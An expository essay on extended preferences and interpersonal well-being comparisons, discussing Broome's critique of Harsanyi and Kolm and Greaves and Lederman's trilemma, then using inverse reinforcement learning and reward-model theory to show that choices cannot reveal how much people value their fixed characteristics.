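W gives both combinations the same value, 3.93, but this doesn't show that they are equally good for her. If we had divided U by c_h/100 before merging, the values would have been 6.55 for (60, 40) and 9.83 for (40, 60), making the second look better. If we had multiplied U by c_h instead, they would have been about 236 and 157, making the first look better. The rule allows both changes, since neither affects what she prefers at any given level of comfort. The overall ranking therefore depends entirely on which numbers we started with. Broome found a similar mistake in a model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari, who avoided it in a later paper.

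### One function, many rankings

The argument about whole lives is more complicated, but Broome thinks it goes wrong in the same place. He writes an extended alternative as a pair (x, χ), where x stands for conditions of life and χ for personal characteristics, rather than as a centred world. Let φ include everything that influences anyone's extended preferences. We can then represent everybody's extended preferences with one causal function,

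U(x, χ; φ).

The function needs no label for the person, because any two people with the same φ have the same preferences. Its form depends on the laws of psychology, which psychologists could in principle discover. Broome accepts all of this for the sake of argument.

Even if one function applies to everyone, Harsanyi still needed to show that everyone has the same ranking. Suppose it were a law of psychology that people like best the language they grew up with. We could use this one law to predict everyone's favourite language from their childhood, but someone who grew up speaking Finnish and someone who grew up speaking Korean would still rank the two languages in opposite orders. Similarly, U gives a ranking of lives for each value of φ. People share a ranking only if those rankings are all the same, and Harsanyi's argument gives no reason to think they are.

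Broome suggests that Harsanyi may have made his mistake because φ, the list of causes after the semicolon, looks redundant. Harsanyi had defined extended alternatives so broadly that (x, χ) already included every cause of preference. But the two lists have different values. The pair (x, χ) describes the life someone is considering, including the influences she would have undergone if she had lived it. φ lists the influences she has actually undergone, which determine how she ranks that life.

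If we ignore this difference, we get another merged function. Let φ(x, χ) stand for the causes that belong to the life (x, χ). Then

W(x, χ) = U(x, χ; φ(x, χ)).

W evaluates each life with the preferences of the person who would be living it. The resulting order need not match anyone's ranking, even though the method sounds fair and gives each life a single number.

### The academic and the financial adviser

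Broome uses his own preferences to test the claim that everyone shares one ranking. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics and the conditions British academics had at the time, than a financial adviser with an adviser's characteristics and conditions. His reason is that an academic has some chance of adding something worthwhile to knowledge. He values knowledge, though he knows he would not value it as he does now if he were an adviser. He expects that an adviser, with her different values, would prefer her own life.

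Some invented numbers show what happens when we merge the two rankings.

| Person doing the ranking | Academic's life | Adviser's life |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 2 | 1 |
| Adviser | 1 | 2 |

W takes the value of the academic's life from the academic's row and the value of the adviser's life from the adviser's row. Both values are 2, so W ranks the lives equally, although neither person does. The transformation rule allows us to multiply the adviser's row by ten, since this doesn't change her preferences. W then compares 2 with 20 and ranks the adviser's life higher. If we multiply the academic's row instead, W ranks his life higher.

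W can even rank two lives in the opposite order from everyone. Suppose the academic envies the adviser. His numbers are 5 for his own life and 6 for hers, while the adviser's are 1 for his life and 2 for her own. Both would rather have the adviser's life, but W ranks the academic's life higher because it compares 5 with 2. W's comparison is reliable only when both lives have the same causes, because both numbers then come from the same row. Two lives might have the same causes if they differ only in something with no effect on preferences.

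If the academic and the adviser still disagree, Kolm can't resolve this by repeating his procedure and adding whatever explains the disagreement to the description, because the description already includes all the causes. The life the academic is considering already includes the adviser's upbringing, but he still considers it with values that came from his own upbringing. Broome thinks Kolm imagined that we escape a cause's influence by contemplating it, and he calls this a fantasy.

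Greaves and Lederman make the same point with a version of the example in which Olga values understanding more than earnings and Neil values earnings more than understanding. The influences that made Olga prefer an academic life to a banker's also made her prefer having academic values and living by them to having a banker's values and living by those. She doesn't much want to be rich, even if she would also care about being rich. Greaves and Lederman think this objection holds whether or not causes fully determine people's preferences, because even a full causal explanation of why Olga and Neil disagree would give them no reason to agree.

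Kolm's procedure seemed to work for wine because the example assumed that Ines and Tom both want to enjoy what they drink. The palate only determines which drink they will enjoy, so once we include it they have nothing left to disagree about. But if Tom disapproves of drinking, he may be glad that he doesn't enjoy wine. He would then rank an untrained palate above a trained one, and Ines might not. So even the ability to enjoy wine, Arrow's own example, is a good only for people who want to enjoy wine.

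A defender of the shared ranking could object that the claim is about what people want for their own sake, and an academic who wants to add to knowledge is not thinking only of himself. This is a reasonable objection to Broome's example, but it does not apply to Harsanyi's two people, one with a taste for adventure and the other with a taste for quiet, because each can be thinking only of her own life. The adventurous one may think a quiet life would be wasted on her, even if she also acquired a taste for quiet.

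### If I had all of someone else's characteristics

Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi and Arrow, mixed in with the first, that does not depend on the causes of preferences. Suppose it would be better for me to live in conditions a with all of Ines's characteristics than in conditions b with all of Tom's. If "all" includes every aspect of a personality, nothing of my own would be left in either life. The first life must then be as good for me as conditions a would be for Ines, and as good for anyone else who took on her characteristics. So the first life would be better than the second for everybody.

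The last step adds the principle that one alternative is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. So if the first life would be better for everyone, everyone prefers it. Broome accepts the earlier steps but denies that this principle holds for extended preferences. He considers two ways of defending it.

One defence is that a life is better for me because I prefer it. This view is natural when I am choosing between flats. But we have already agreed that the first life would be as good for me as conditions a would be for Ines. If my preference made the first life the better one for me, it would also make Ines in conditions a better off than Tom in conditions b. Broome thinks my preferences can hardly determine which of two other people is better off.

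On the other defence, how good a life is does not depend on preferences, but people tend to prefer what is better for them. Some people are misinformed or irrational, so the argument can show at most that rational, well-informed people agree. Harsanyi and Arrow both accepted this limit. The economists Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and John Roemer developed a theory meant to overcome it.

Broome does not believe even the weaker conclusion. He values chances to add to knowledge, while the adviser values an opulent life, and Broome doubts that either of them is irrational, badly informed or objectively wrong. A life can contain different kinds of good, and he thinks no objective scale fully determines how to weigh them against each other. Some lives are certainly better than others, but probably not every pair of lives can be objectively ranked. People who hold that a good life consists of just one thing,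 such as happiness, can avoid this problem by ranking lives by how much of it they contain. Broome suspects that Harsanyi and Arrow implicitly relied on such a view.

Greaves and Lederman also consider preferences that are self-interested, rational and fully informed. If being rational only means having something like consistent preferences, they see no obvious way for information to make Olga and Neil agree. We could define rationality more strictly, so that anyone who gave too little weight to understanding counted as irrational. But then we would already have decided which lives are better without relying on people's preferences.

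### What Harsanyi and Arrow conceded

In his later paper, Harsanyi relies much less on psychological laws. He says we know far too little about them to work out how satisfied people are, so we have to rely on empathy, setting aside our own attitudes as far as we can. He compares this to a historian with strong political opinions who tries to write about the past objectively. The historian will not fully succeed, but Harsanyi thinks he can come reasonably close. Different people may therefore reach somewhat different conclusions about the same two lives, though he expects them to be similar most of the time.

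This claim is more modest than the one Harsanyi made in 1977, and it may not be able to support a shared preference. If the academic sets aside everything he values, he has no basis for ranking the lives. If he keeps some of his values, we would need a reason to think the adviser keeps the same ones.

Another of Harsanyi's examples makes it harder to find such a reason. Peter could become a good mathematician or a good historian, and chooses history because he expects to find it more satisfying. Other people might rightly tell him that he has misjudged his abilities or his chances of finding a job. But if Peter has no wish to be guided by the intrinsic value of each subject, Harsanyi thinks it would be inappropriate to call his choice wrong on the grounds that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable. He also says that when well-informed people have different preferences, only their personal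 attitudes can explain the difference. This seems equally true of the academic and the adviser.

Arrow had doubts about his own argument. If your satisfaction depends on an inner quality that I lack, then I have never experienced what I am supposed to judge. I can only guess, and my guess may differ from yours, yet his construction requires everyone to reach the same answer. Arrow also worried that describing a person as a list of qualities denies her individuality in some deep sense, though he found this hard to express and was not sure he wanted to defend it.

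Arrow's first doubt concerns what people know about each other. Two people with the same ranking could still disagree if they had to guess what a life is like. Better information would remove this difficulty but not Broome's, because the academic and the adviser could disagree even if each knew everything about the other's life.

### Could a defender answer Broome?

Broome restated his case in a later essay, "Extended preferences" (1998), where he also argued that it refutes the view that all our information about well-being must come from preferences. The essay appeared in the collection *Preferences* with a reply by Rudolf Schüssler, "Wish You Were Me", that also comments on Harsanyi. A defender of the argument from causes would have to show that people with different histories rank the same fully described lives in the same order. Showing that their histories explain their rankings would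 not be enough, since Broome already grants this.

Greaves and Lederman also cite a 2002 statement of Kolm's argument, on pages 165 to 167. The section on fundamental preference in the 1997 translation also starts on page 165, and Kolm writes in the translation's foreword that the 1971 text is unmodified. The 2002 version therefore probably repeats the original argument rather than answering Broome.

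The foreword is newer and suggests a better defence. Kolm points out that economists have used "utility" both for a person's ranking and for levels of something she experiences, such as satisfaction, happiness or suffering. He adds that we can say one such level is higher or lower than another without units to measure them.

If U stands for levels of satisfaction, the transformation rule no longer applies. We could not multiply the adviser's row by ten and leave the academic's alone, because a 2 in one row would have to mean the same level of satisfaction as a 2 in the other. W would then rank lives by how satisfied the people living them are. Assuming we can compare satisfaction between people at all, there would be just one such ranking, no matter who did the comparing.

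This rescues W, but W would then rank lives by satisfaction, and people need not prefer the more satisfied life. The academic might accept that the adviser is more satisfied than he is and still prefer his own life. Harsanyi cannot easily deny this. He says that comparing two people's utility means asking how much satisfaction each gets from his own position, but he also argues, like Adler in the case of Fakespeare, that people want real achievements, not just the belief that they have them. When he imagines Socrates comparing himself with a fool, he says Socrates needs a sympathetic understanding of the fool's values to judge how satisfied the fool is. Socrates could have that understanding, conclude that the fool is more satisfied, and still not want to be him.

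People may still agree about a lot. Harsanyi thinks our basic desires are remarkably similar because we share a human nature and biological needs, and he gives friendship as an example of something most people value. If he is right, people's rankings of lives will overlap, and we can find out how much only by studying what people want. The academic and the adviser disagree about which of the two lives they would rather have, but both would presumably prefer either life without chronic pain to the same life with it.

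## What these preferences can say about who is better off

Theorists wanted extended preferences in order to compare how well off different people are. Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and any theory of well-being should be able to explain why. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) uses this example to introduce a problem for the preference-satisfaction theory, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers.

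Defenders of this theory set aside preferences that do not concern the person's own life, such as a wish to help a charity, and correct the rest for false beliefs and inconsistency. The result is a separate ranking of situations for each person. Agnes's and Brandon's rankings show which situations are better for each of them, but not whether Agnes is better off than Brandon. Some other theories avoid this problem. If well-being consists in pleasure, for example, we could in principle compare Agnes's brain with Brandon's.

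We compare people's gains and losses as well as how well off they are. Someone who gives five dollars for a mosquito net loses much less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain, which is presumably why he gives it. Some economists have tried to avoid such comparisons by asking only whether the people who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose. Greaves and Lederman reply that this test still relies on comparisons, because it treats an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone, rich or poor. Other economists use social welfare functions, which rank policies by how well off they leave each person. Adler (2011), in *Harsanyi 2.0*, used extended preferences to make the comparisons these functions require.

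Arrow had a further reason to be interested, because he had proved that no method of turning separate individual rankings into a ranking for society meets a short list of reasonable conditions. His 1978 article explains that this changes if we can also compare one person's level with another's. Given some further conditions, the only methods left are putting the worst off first and putting the best off first, and a very weak fairness requirement rules out the second. But Arrow did not think comparing levels was enough. We expect future generations to be better off than we are, so under a rule that puts the worst off first we would save nothing for them, even if a small sacrifice now would bring them a large gain. To weigh the sacrifice against the gain, we also have to compare amounts.

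A single extended ranking could provide both kinds of comparison. If Makena prefers (b, Makena) to (b, Laurence), her ranking compares two people. If she also ranks gambles between extended alternatives, we can build a utility function from her preferences, as with Anna's tea and coffee, and compare the sizes of the steps. Theorists dispute whether such steps measure amounts of well-being. If everyone had the same extended ranking, theorists could use that one. But if Broome is right that people's extended rankings can differ, theorists need a way to combine them.

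### The principle of acceptance

From here on, ≻_i stands for person i's preferences, and ≻ without a subscript means "is better off than". As before, (w, i) stands for being person i in situation w. If preferences determine well-being, the combined ranking has to satisfy

(w, i) ≻ (z, i) if and only if (w, i) ≻_i (z, i).

A person's own ranking of her possible lives determines which is better for her. For example, if Makena prefers meat to fish, she is better off with meat.

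Harsanyi's principle of acceptance adds the requirement that if person i ranks one of her possible lives at least as high as another, everyone else must do so too. Laurence likes fish, but if Makena likes meat at least as much as fish, he must not prefer being Makena and eating fish to being Makena and eating meat. He can still prefer being Laurence to being Makena, because the principle applies only when both lives belong to the same person.

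Greaves and Lederman argue that without something like this principle, the combined ranking can go round in a circle. They state the argument for any two people, i and j. Let i be Olga, who wants to be an academic, and j be Neil, who wants to be a banker. In situation w both have the job they want, and in z they have swapped jobs. Each keeps the same values in both situations. To complete the example, suppose that Olga would be the better banker and Neil the better academic. When they compare lives, both care first about which job they would have and then about how good they would be at it. They therefore rank the four lives like this:

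| Rank | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neil as an academic (z, j) | Olga as a banker (z, i) |
| 2 | Olga as an academic (w, i) | Neil as a banker (w, j) |
| 3 | Olga as a banker (z, i) | Neil as an academic (z, j) |
| 4 | Neil as a banker (w, j) | Olga as an academic (w, i) |

Now assume that if everyone prefers one life to another, it is the better life. Four comparisons follow:

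1. (w, i) ≻ (z, i), because Olga would rather be an academic, and her ranking settles which of her own lives is better for her.
2. (z, i) ≻ (w, j), because both of them would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker.
3. (w, j) ≻ (z, j), because Neil would rather be a banker, and his ranking settles which of his own lives is better for him.
4. (z, j) ≻ (w, i), because both of them would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic.

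Put together, these give

(w, i) ≻ (z, i) ≻ (w, j) ≻ (z, j) ≻ (w, i).

When we combine Olga's and Neil's rankings, we get a circle in which Olga's life as an academic comes out better than a life that is itself better than hers. Each ranking is consistent on its own and runs from first to last.

A theorist could avoid the circle by denying that a life everyone prefers is better, but this hardly fits a theory that explains well-being by preferences. She could also deny that people's own rankings settle what is better for them, but that would mean giving up the preference-satisfaction theory. Greaves and Lederman therefore think the theorist has to deny that rational, well-informed people could have the rankings in the table. The principle of acceptance would let her do so. It requires Olga to rank Neil as a banker at least as high as Neil as an academic, but Olga ranks the banker last and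 the academic first. If Olga changed this to satisfy the principle and kept her other preferences, her own ranking would form the same circle, so she could not consistently hold all these preferences.

### Why Olga might not accept Neil's ranking

Harsanyi defended acceptance as a form of consumer sovereignty, the idea that a person's own preferences define her interests, whatever others think is good for her. Greaves and Lederman reply that this explains why a preference-satisfaction theorist needs the principle to be true, but gives no reason to think it is. Respect for other people's choices doesn't require the principle either. For example, Quinn can agree that Petra should order whatever she likes in a restaurant and still think that, if he were Petra, with all her tastes, he would rather eat the fish she dislikes.

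The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued instead that Quinn can consider Petra's life only by imagining being Petra, so he must get the same utility from it as she does. But two people can imagine exactly the same life and react to it differently. Quinn may have to understand how Petra feels about fish before his preference is well informed, but he can understand her feelings without having to rank her lives as she does.

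Olga's values also give her a positive reason to disagree with Neil. She thinks little of a banker's ambitions, and she might prefer that, if she had to have them, they came to nothing and she spent her life in a university. She can admit that frustration is bad, which may be why she would rather be an academic who wants to be one than an academic who longs to be a banker. But she might still prefer either life to a successful career in banking.

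A defender of the principle could object, as with Broome's academic, that Olga is not thinking only of herself. But if the only reason for saying so is that Olga disagrees with Neil about his lives, the defender has assumed the principle.

### The trilemma

Greaves and Lederman conclude that a theorist who relies on extended preferences has three options, all of them bad.

The theorist can keep modest standards for the preferences that count, requiring only that people be consistent and know the relevant facts. Olga and Neil can meet these standards and still have the rankings in the table. To avoid the circle, the theorist then has to overrule one of them about his or her own life, which conflicts with the theory she set out to defend. She might hold, for instance, that Olga is no better off as an academic, although Olga prefers being one and has made no mistake.

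She can also ask more of ideal preferences. A fully informed person would presumably know which lives are better, and it seems irrational to believe that a life is at least as good as another without ranking it at least as high. Writing ⪰ for "at least as well off as" and ⪰_k for "person k ranks at least as high as", this gives

if a ⪰ b, then a ⪰_k b for every person k.

The principle of acceptance now follows. If Neil ranks his life as a banker at least as high as his life as an academic, then the banker's life is at least as good for him, so Olga must rank it at least as high too. But she and Neil may still disagree about whether it is better to be Olga the academic or Neil the banker. If they do, Olga's life cannot be at least as good as Neil's, because Neil would then have to rank it at least as high as his own. For the same reason, Neil's life cannot be at least as good as Olga's. Neither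 is better off than the other and they are not equally well off, so their lives are incomparable.

This may be the right answer for Olga and Neil, but the same argument applies whenever two people have opposite preferences about a pair of lives. In a country of several million, somebody probably thinks that education makes a life worse. We could then no longer say that one of two otherwise similar lives is better because it contains more education. Other people will have unusual views about health, pleasure or achievement. The theorist wanted to explain why Queen Victoria was better off than a Roman slave, but might be unable to if even one person would rather be the slave.

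Finally, she can strengthen the condition to say that an ideal person ranks a at least as high as b if and only if a is at least as good as b. All ideal rankings are then the same, so Olga and Neil, who each prefer their own life, cannot both be rational. Whoever has the worse life is irrational to prefer it, and if neither life is better, both are irrational.

Greaves and Lederman accept that this view is consistent and may be the best one available to her, but they find it very unattractive. We could no longer work out Olga's ideal preferences by studying Olga alone, because they would have to match everyone else's. Her ideal preferences might have been different if Neil had never existed, even if she cared nothing about him. They might also have little to do with what she values now. Correcting Ahmed's belief about when he must leave for his train does not change what he wants from the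 evening, but Olga might have to stop valuing understanding above money to agree with Neil. This would bother some preference-satisfaction theorists less, because they already allow ideal preferences to depart from a person's present values.

The view is also circular, which is harder to accept. Olga's preferences are rational only if they match the facts about well-being, but those facts hold because rational people have the preferences they do. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then counting people as rational only if they believe mathematical truths. Such an explanation doesn't show why the answer is 2 rather than 3.

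### Combining rankings that differ

The trilemma arises even if there is a good way to combine people's rankings. Finding one is a separate problem, which Greaves and Lederman take up in their companion paper. Adler replaces Harsanyi's single shared ranking with many sympathetic spectators, whose rankings may differ. According to Greaves and Lederman, he recommended in 2012 that one life count as at least as good as another if and only if everyone ranks it at least as high. Under this rule, two lives are incomparable if spectators rank them in opposite orders.

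Adler accepts that a ranking of well-being will have gaps, and he counts it as making some interpersonal comparisons if it compares even one life with a life of someone else. But this rule could leave very few lives comparable. Adler sometimes suggests including every ranking that anyone could have had. If rationality requires only consistency, then for every ranking someone could have, someone could also have its exact reverse, so every strict preference would be contradicted by another. Including only the rankings of actual people, corrected for errors, does not fully solve the problem, because a single person with unusual preferences is enough to make two lives incomparable.

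Greaves and Lederman prove that many other rules have the same weakness. Suppose that people could have a wide variety of rankings, and that a rule for combining them meets four conditions:

- If everyone prefers a to b, then a is better than b.
- If a is better than b and b is better than c, then a is better than c.
- How a compares with b depends only on how people rank a and b, not on how they rank anything else.
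- The rule treats people alike. Annie's preferences can count for more than Ben's when the lives are Annie's, provided that Ben's count for more when the lives are his.

Given these conditions and a further trivial one, everyone has a veto, meaning that if even one person prefers a to b, the rule cannot rank b as better than a. Greaves and Lederman call such rules spineless. Their theorem is closely related to Arrow's, but unlike his, it does not assume that the combined ranking is complete.

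Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the third condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In elections, rules that violate it may give voters a reason to misreport their preferences, but that concern doesn't apply here because nobody is voting. One example is the Kemeny–Young rule. For each possible ranking, we count how many pairs of lives each person ranks the other way and add up the counts. We then choose the ranking with the lowest total. Suppose 99 people prefer an educated life to an uneducated one and one person disagrees. Ranking the educated life higher gives a total of 1, and ranking it lower gives 99, so the lone dissenter no longer has a veto. Greaves and Lederman do not endorse this rule as it stands, because it ignores the extra information in people's preferences between gambles. They suggest looking for a version that uses it.

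Even an improved version might face other objections. With only two lives to compare, the Kemeny–Young rule is a majority vote, and it is hard to believe that Olga is better off than Neil because more people would rather be her. The rule also gives Neil no special say in ranking the lives he could lead. Unless everyone else accepts his ranking, a majority who admire scholarship could make it true that he is better off as an academic.

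### Comparing positions or strengths of desire

Another rule that violates independence, the Borda rule, gives each life points according to its position in each person's ranking and adds up the points. Greaves and Lederman object that anyone willing to rely on positions can compare people without using extended preferences at all. They call this approach structuralism. Let n(i, x) be the position of situation x in i's ranking of ordinary situations, counting from the bottom. Then i in x is exactly as well off as j in y if

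n(i, x) = n(j, y),

and we can compare gains by counting how many places each person moves up.

Suppose Olga and Neil each rank three possible situations from least liked (1) to most liked (3), and each is in the one they like best. Both are at position 3, so they count as equally well off. Now add a fourth situation, which never comes about and which Olga likes least and Neil likes best. Olga's situation moves up to position 4 while Neil's stays at 3, so she now counts as better off, although nothing in either of their lives has changed.

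When we know people's utility functions, we can instead give everyone's best situation the value 1 and everyone's worst the value 0. But suppose the only options are flavours of ice cream, and Kate cares about flavour far more than John does. Going from the worst flavour to the best would count as a gain of 1 for both of them. Including every conceivable situation would help, because flavour would then take up only a tiny part of John's scale. However, we would have to assume that the difference between the best and worst of these situations matters equally to everyone, and it is unclear which situations are conceivable. We could also use other common scales, such as one that gives everyone's utilities the same average and spread, so we would need a reason to choose one method over the others.

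The other approach that Greaves and Lederman leave open, which they call primitivism, treats strength of desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people. We say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does, or that one player wants to win more than her opponent. On this approach, how strongly people want the situations they are in determines how well off they are, and how strongly they prefer one situation to another determines the size of a gain. Greaves and Lederman think primitivism has as good a chance as structuralism, though few people have explored it. They mention the worry that saying one player wants victory more may only mean that she prefers winning to losing by a greater amount. In that case, we could still compare people's gains, but not how well off they are.

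In *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, Gandjour (2024) discusses Adler's model and an older one by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we naturally compare our own beliefs and desires with other people's when we interpret their behaviour. Gandjour concludes that the recent models, like Harsanyi's, do not let us compare how strong different people's preferences are. Choices between gambles would not show whose preferences are stronger either. If Kate cared twice as much as John about everything, but their preferences were otherwise alike, both would accept and refuse the same gambles.

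## Why choices leave preferences about fixed characteristics open

Choices don't show whether Kate's preferences are stronger than John's. Even for Kate alone, they don't show how much she values the characteristics she would have whatever she chose. Computer scientists have studied in detail what choices can show, because they want machines to learn what people value by observing their behaviour. Their methods let us identify exactly which part of a person's preferences choices don't reveal.

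### From behaviour to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that it is often easier to write down what a task should achieve than to list the steps. For many tasks, though, nobody knows how to write down the reward either.

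Inverse reinforcement learning extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*). It takes as input a description of the agent's situation and the agent's behaviour. The description gives the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The behaviour can be either a policy, which is a complete rule for what the agent does in every state, or a sample of the paths it took. The output is a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal.

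Suppose a driver takes a 12-minute smooth road rather than a 10-minute road with four speed bumps. We assume each minute lowers her reward by 1 and each bump lowers it by w. Since she chose the smooth road, −12 is greater than −10 − 4w, so w is more than 0.5. On another trip she accepts four bumps to save five minutes, so w is less than 1.25. Further trips would narrow the range. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and gave driving as a possible application.

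Real drivers also take wrong turnings, and one odd trip should not rule out an otherwise good explanation. Many methods therefore assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. If u(a) is the value of option a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / Σ_b exp(βu(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available options and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Economists call this a logit model, and computer scientists call someone who fits it Boltzmann-rational. Maximum causal entropy, which the *Primer* called the most popular formulation in 2022, extends the idea to sequences of decisions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not look for a single best reward function. They combine prior beliefs with the observed actions to get a probability for each candidate.

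### Learning from pairwise judgements

Observers can also ask people to compare things. Developers of chatbots show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, by assuming that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

A program adjusts the scores to make people's actual judgements as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A to B, the best fit has r_A − r_B equal to ln(73/27), or about 1. In practice the program computes each score from the answer's text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

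Only the difference between the two scores affects the fit, so scores of 1 and 0 fit as well as 101 and 100. This rarely matters to developers, who according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mostly aim to make a model perform well at particular skills, not to check its scores against particular values.

### The concert and the film

Let x be what a person chooses and χ a characteristic that is the same under every option she has. Let u(x, χ) represent her preferences, and take any function g of the characteristic. Now compare u with

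u′(x, χ) = u(x, χ) + g(χ).

For any two options x and y,

u′(x, χ) − u′(y, χ) = u(x, χ) − u(y, χ),

because g(χ) appears in both terms and cancels. A person who always picks the best option therefore chooses the same one under u′ as under u. A logit chooser also behaves identically, since adding g(χ) multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same number, exp(βg(χ)).

For example, Lena is musical and is choosing between a concert, with utility 2, and a film, with utility 1. With β = 1, she picks the concert with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.731. Suppose being musical is also worth +5 or −5 to her. She is musical whichever she picks, so this value is added to both utilities and the probability stays at 0.731.

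| Value of being musical | Concert | Film | Probability of choosing the concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| +5 | 7 | 6 | 0.731 |
| −5 | −3 | −4 | 0.731 |

In the second row Lena is very glad to be musical, and in the third she would much rather not be, perhaps because her musicality led her parents to push her into years of practice. An observer who followed her every evening for fifty years would learn that a concert is worth 1 more to her than a film, but not which row is correct, so g(χ) is not identified in the statistical sense.

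Lena's choices do show something about music, because she might prefer concerts to films less strongly, or even prefer films, if she had no ear for it. But they show how she ranks evenings given that she is musical, and she could rank them this way whether or not she likes being musical.

Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons have the same limitation. Suppose a developer adds a description of the user to the input, so that the model can score the same answer differently for different people. Both answers in any comparison are for the same user, so any part of the score that depends only on the user cancels out. If the model scores answers for musical users higher on average than answers for unmusical ones, the difference may be an artifact of training, and the developer can't conclude that musical users are better served.

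Choices between gambles do not help either, because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, so g(χ) still adds the same amount to every option. However, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that decisions under uncertainty can reveal other preferences that clear-cut decisions do not. In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for heart attacks. If tests always settled the matter, every doctor would treat the same patients. When the doctor is unsure, the probability of a heart attack at which she starts treating patients shows how she weighs a missed heart attack against a needless treatment.

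Suppose a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm, a missed heart attack does 9, and correct decisions do none. The doctor then treats anyone whose probability of having a heart attack is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If we add 100 units to the harm of every heart attack, treated or not, a missed one does 109 and a treated one does 100. Treatment still prevents 9 units, so the threshold stays at 0.1. The doctor's decisions therefore show how much she thinks treatment matters when someone is having a heart attack, but not how much worse she thinks it is to have one than not to.

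The same reasoning applies to people who are unsure of their own characteristics. A beginner who does not know whether she has musical talent may pay for a few lessons to find out. Her decision depends on what she could do with the lessons in either case, but not on whether she would like to have talent.

### Many decisions, and the chance to stop

In a sequence of decisions, g(χ) adds to the reward at every step. Suppose it is 5 a step and the discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. Over an endless sequence this adds

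5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50

to the value of every policy. Two policies worth 30 and 20 are now worth 80 and 70, and the agent still follows the better one.

This is a simple case of what computer scientists call potential shaping. Take any function Φ of the state, and whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole path these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on where the agent started. With Φ = −50 everywhere and γ = 0.9, the addition is −45 + 50, or 5 a step. Researchers have known since 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that even a complete record of how a Boltzmann-rational agent acts in every state leaves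 this freedom.

The additions no longer cancel when the agent can end the task, because by convention it receives nothing after the end, so Φ has to be 0 there. Suppose an agent gets −2 for each step it continues and 0 once it stops. Continuing indefinitely is worth −20, so it stops at once. If we add 5 to the reward for each step it continues, continuing indefinitely is worth 30, so it never stops. The constant changes the agent's behaviour because the agent can choose how many times to receive it.

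For the same reason, comparisons between stretches of different lengths can reveal a constant. If people compare three steps with five, a constant of 5 per step adds more to the longer stretch. Skalse and colleagues show that an unlimited number of noisy comparisons of this kind, including comparisons with a stretch of no steps, would determine the reward for everything that can happen.

But the exception doesn't help with Lena, because she is still musical when she leaves the concert hall. She keeps whatever value being musical has for her, so that value cancels again. An observer could use the exception only if the end of an activity also ended the characteristic, and for a lifelong characteristic the only such activity is living. Lena's going on living reflects everything she values at once, and it bears on how being musical compares with not being alive rather than with being unmusical.

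### Pooling people who differ

An observer might try to fill the gap by also watching unmusical people. Suppose they choose the concert with probability 0.269, so the film is worth 1 more to them. The observer can then write down utilities for both types, but has to add an unknown constant to each row.

| | Concert | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Musical people | 2 + a | 1 + a |
| Unmusical people | 0 + b | 1 + b |

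If a and b are both 0, a musical person's favourite evening is worth 2 and an unmusical person's is worth 1, so it looks better to be musical. If b is 3 instead, the unmusical person's favourite evening is worth 4, and it looks better to be unmusical. Both versions predict the same choices for everyone, and adding more people or evenings would not change this.

The observer has estimated u(x; φ) only up to a separate constant for each value of φ. This is a case of Broome's rule that each value of a cause can have its own order-preserving transformation. A logit model allows fewer transformations, because the observer can infer the size of utility differences between options from how often people pick the worse one. Comparing these differences across types requires assuming that both are equally reliable. If musical people choose more carefully, the observer cannot compare their utility differences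 with anyone else's.

The observer could set the constants correctly and still not know what Lena prefers, because she may rank an unmusical life differently from the people who live it, just as Broome's academic ranks the adviser's life differently from how the adviser does. Even if Kolm were right that everyone shares one fundamental preference, people's choices would not reveal it here, because nobody in the example ever chooses between being musical and being unmusical.

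Pooling can help predict what Lena would choose after a change in her characteristics. It suggests, for example, that she would probably go to more films if she lost her ear for music. But she might dread that loss even if the prediction is correct.

### When the characteristic is one of the options

The derivation assumes that χ is the same under every option, so g(χ) affects choices again when someone can alter χ. Hugo is unmusical and hears of a course that would reliably make him musical. The course costs him 3 in time and money. If being musical would be worth 5 more to him than being unmusical, a logit model with β = 1 predicts that he takes the course with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. If it would be worth 5 less, the probability is about 0.0003. One decision about the course is therefore stronger evidence of whether he would prefer to be musical than any number of choices about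 evenings out.

Hugo's decision to sign up for the course is evidence of how he values the difference now, when he is unmusical and has lived as an unmusical man. He may see it differently after the course, and his later choices between concerts and films will again not show whether he is glad to have changed. As with other choices, signing up is also hard to interpret, because Hugo may not believe that the course works or may mainly want to meet people.

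### How this gap differs from others

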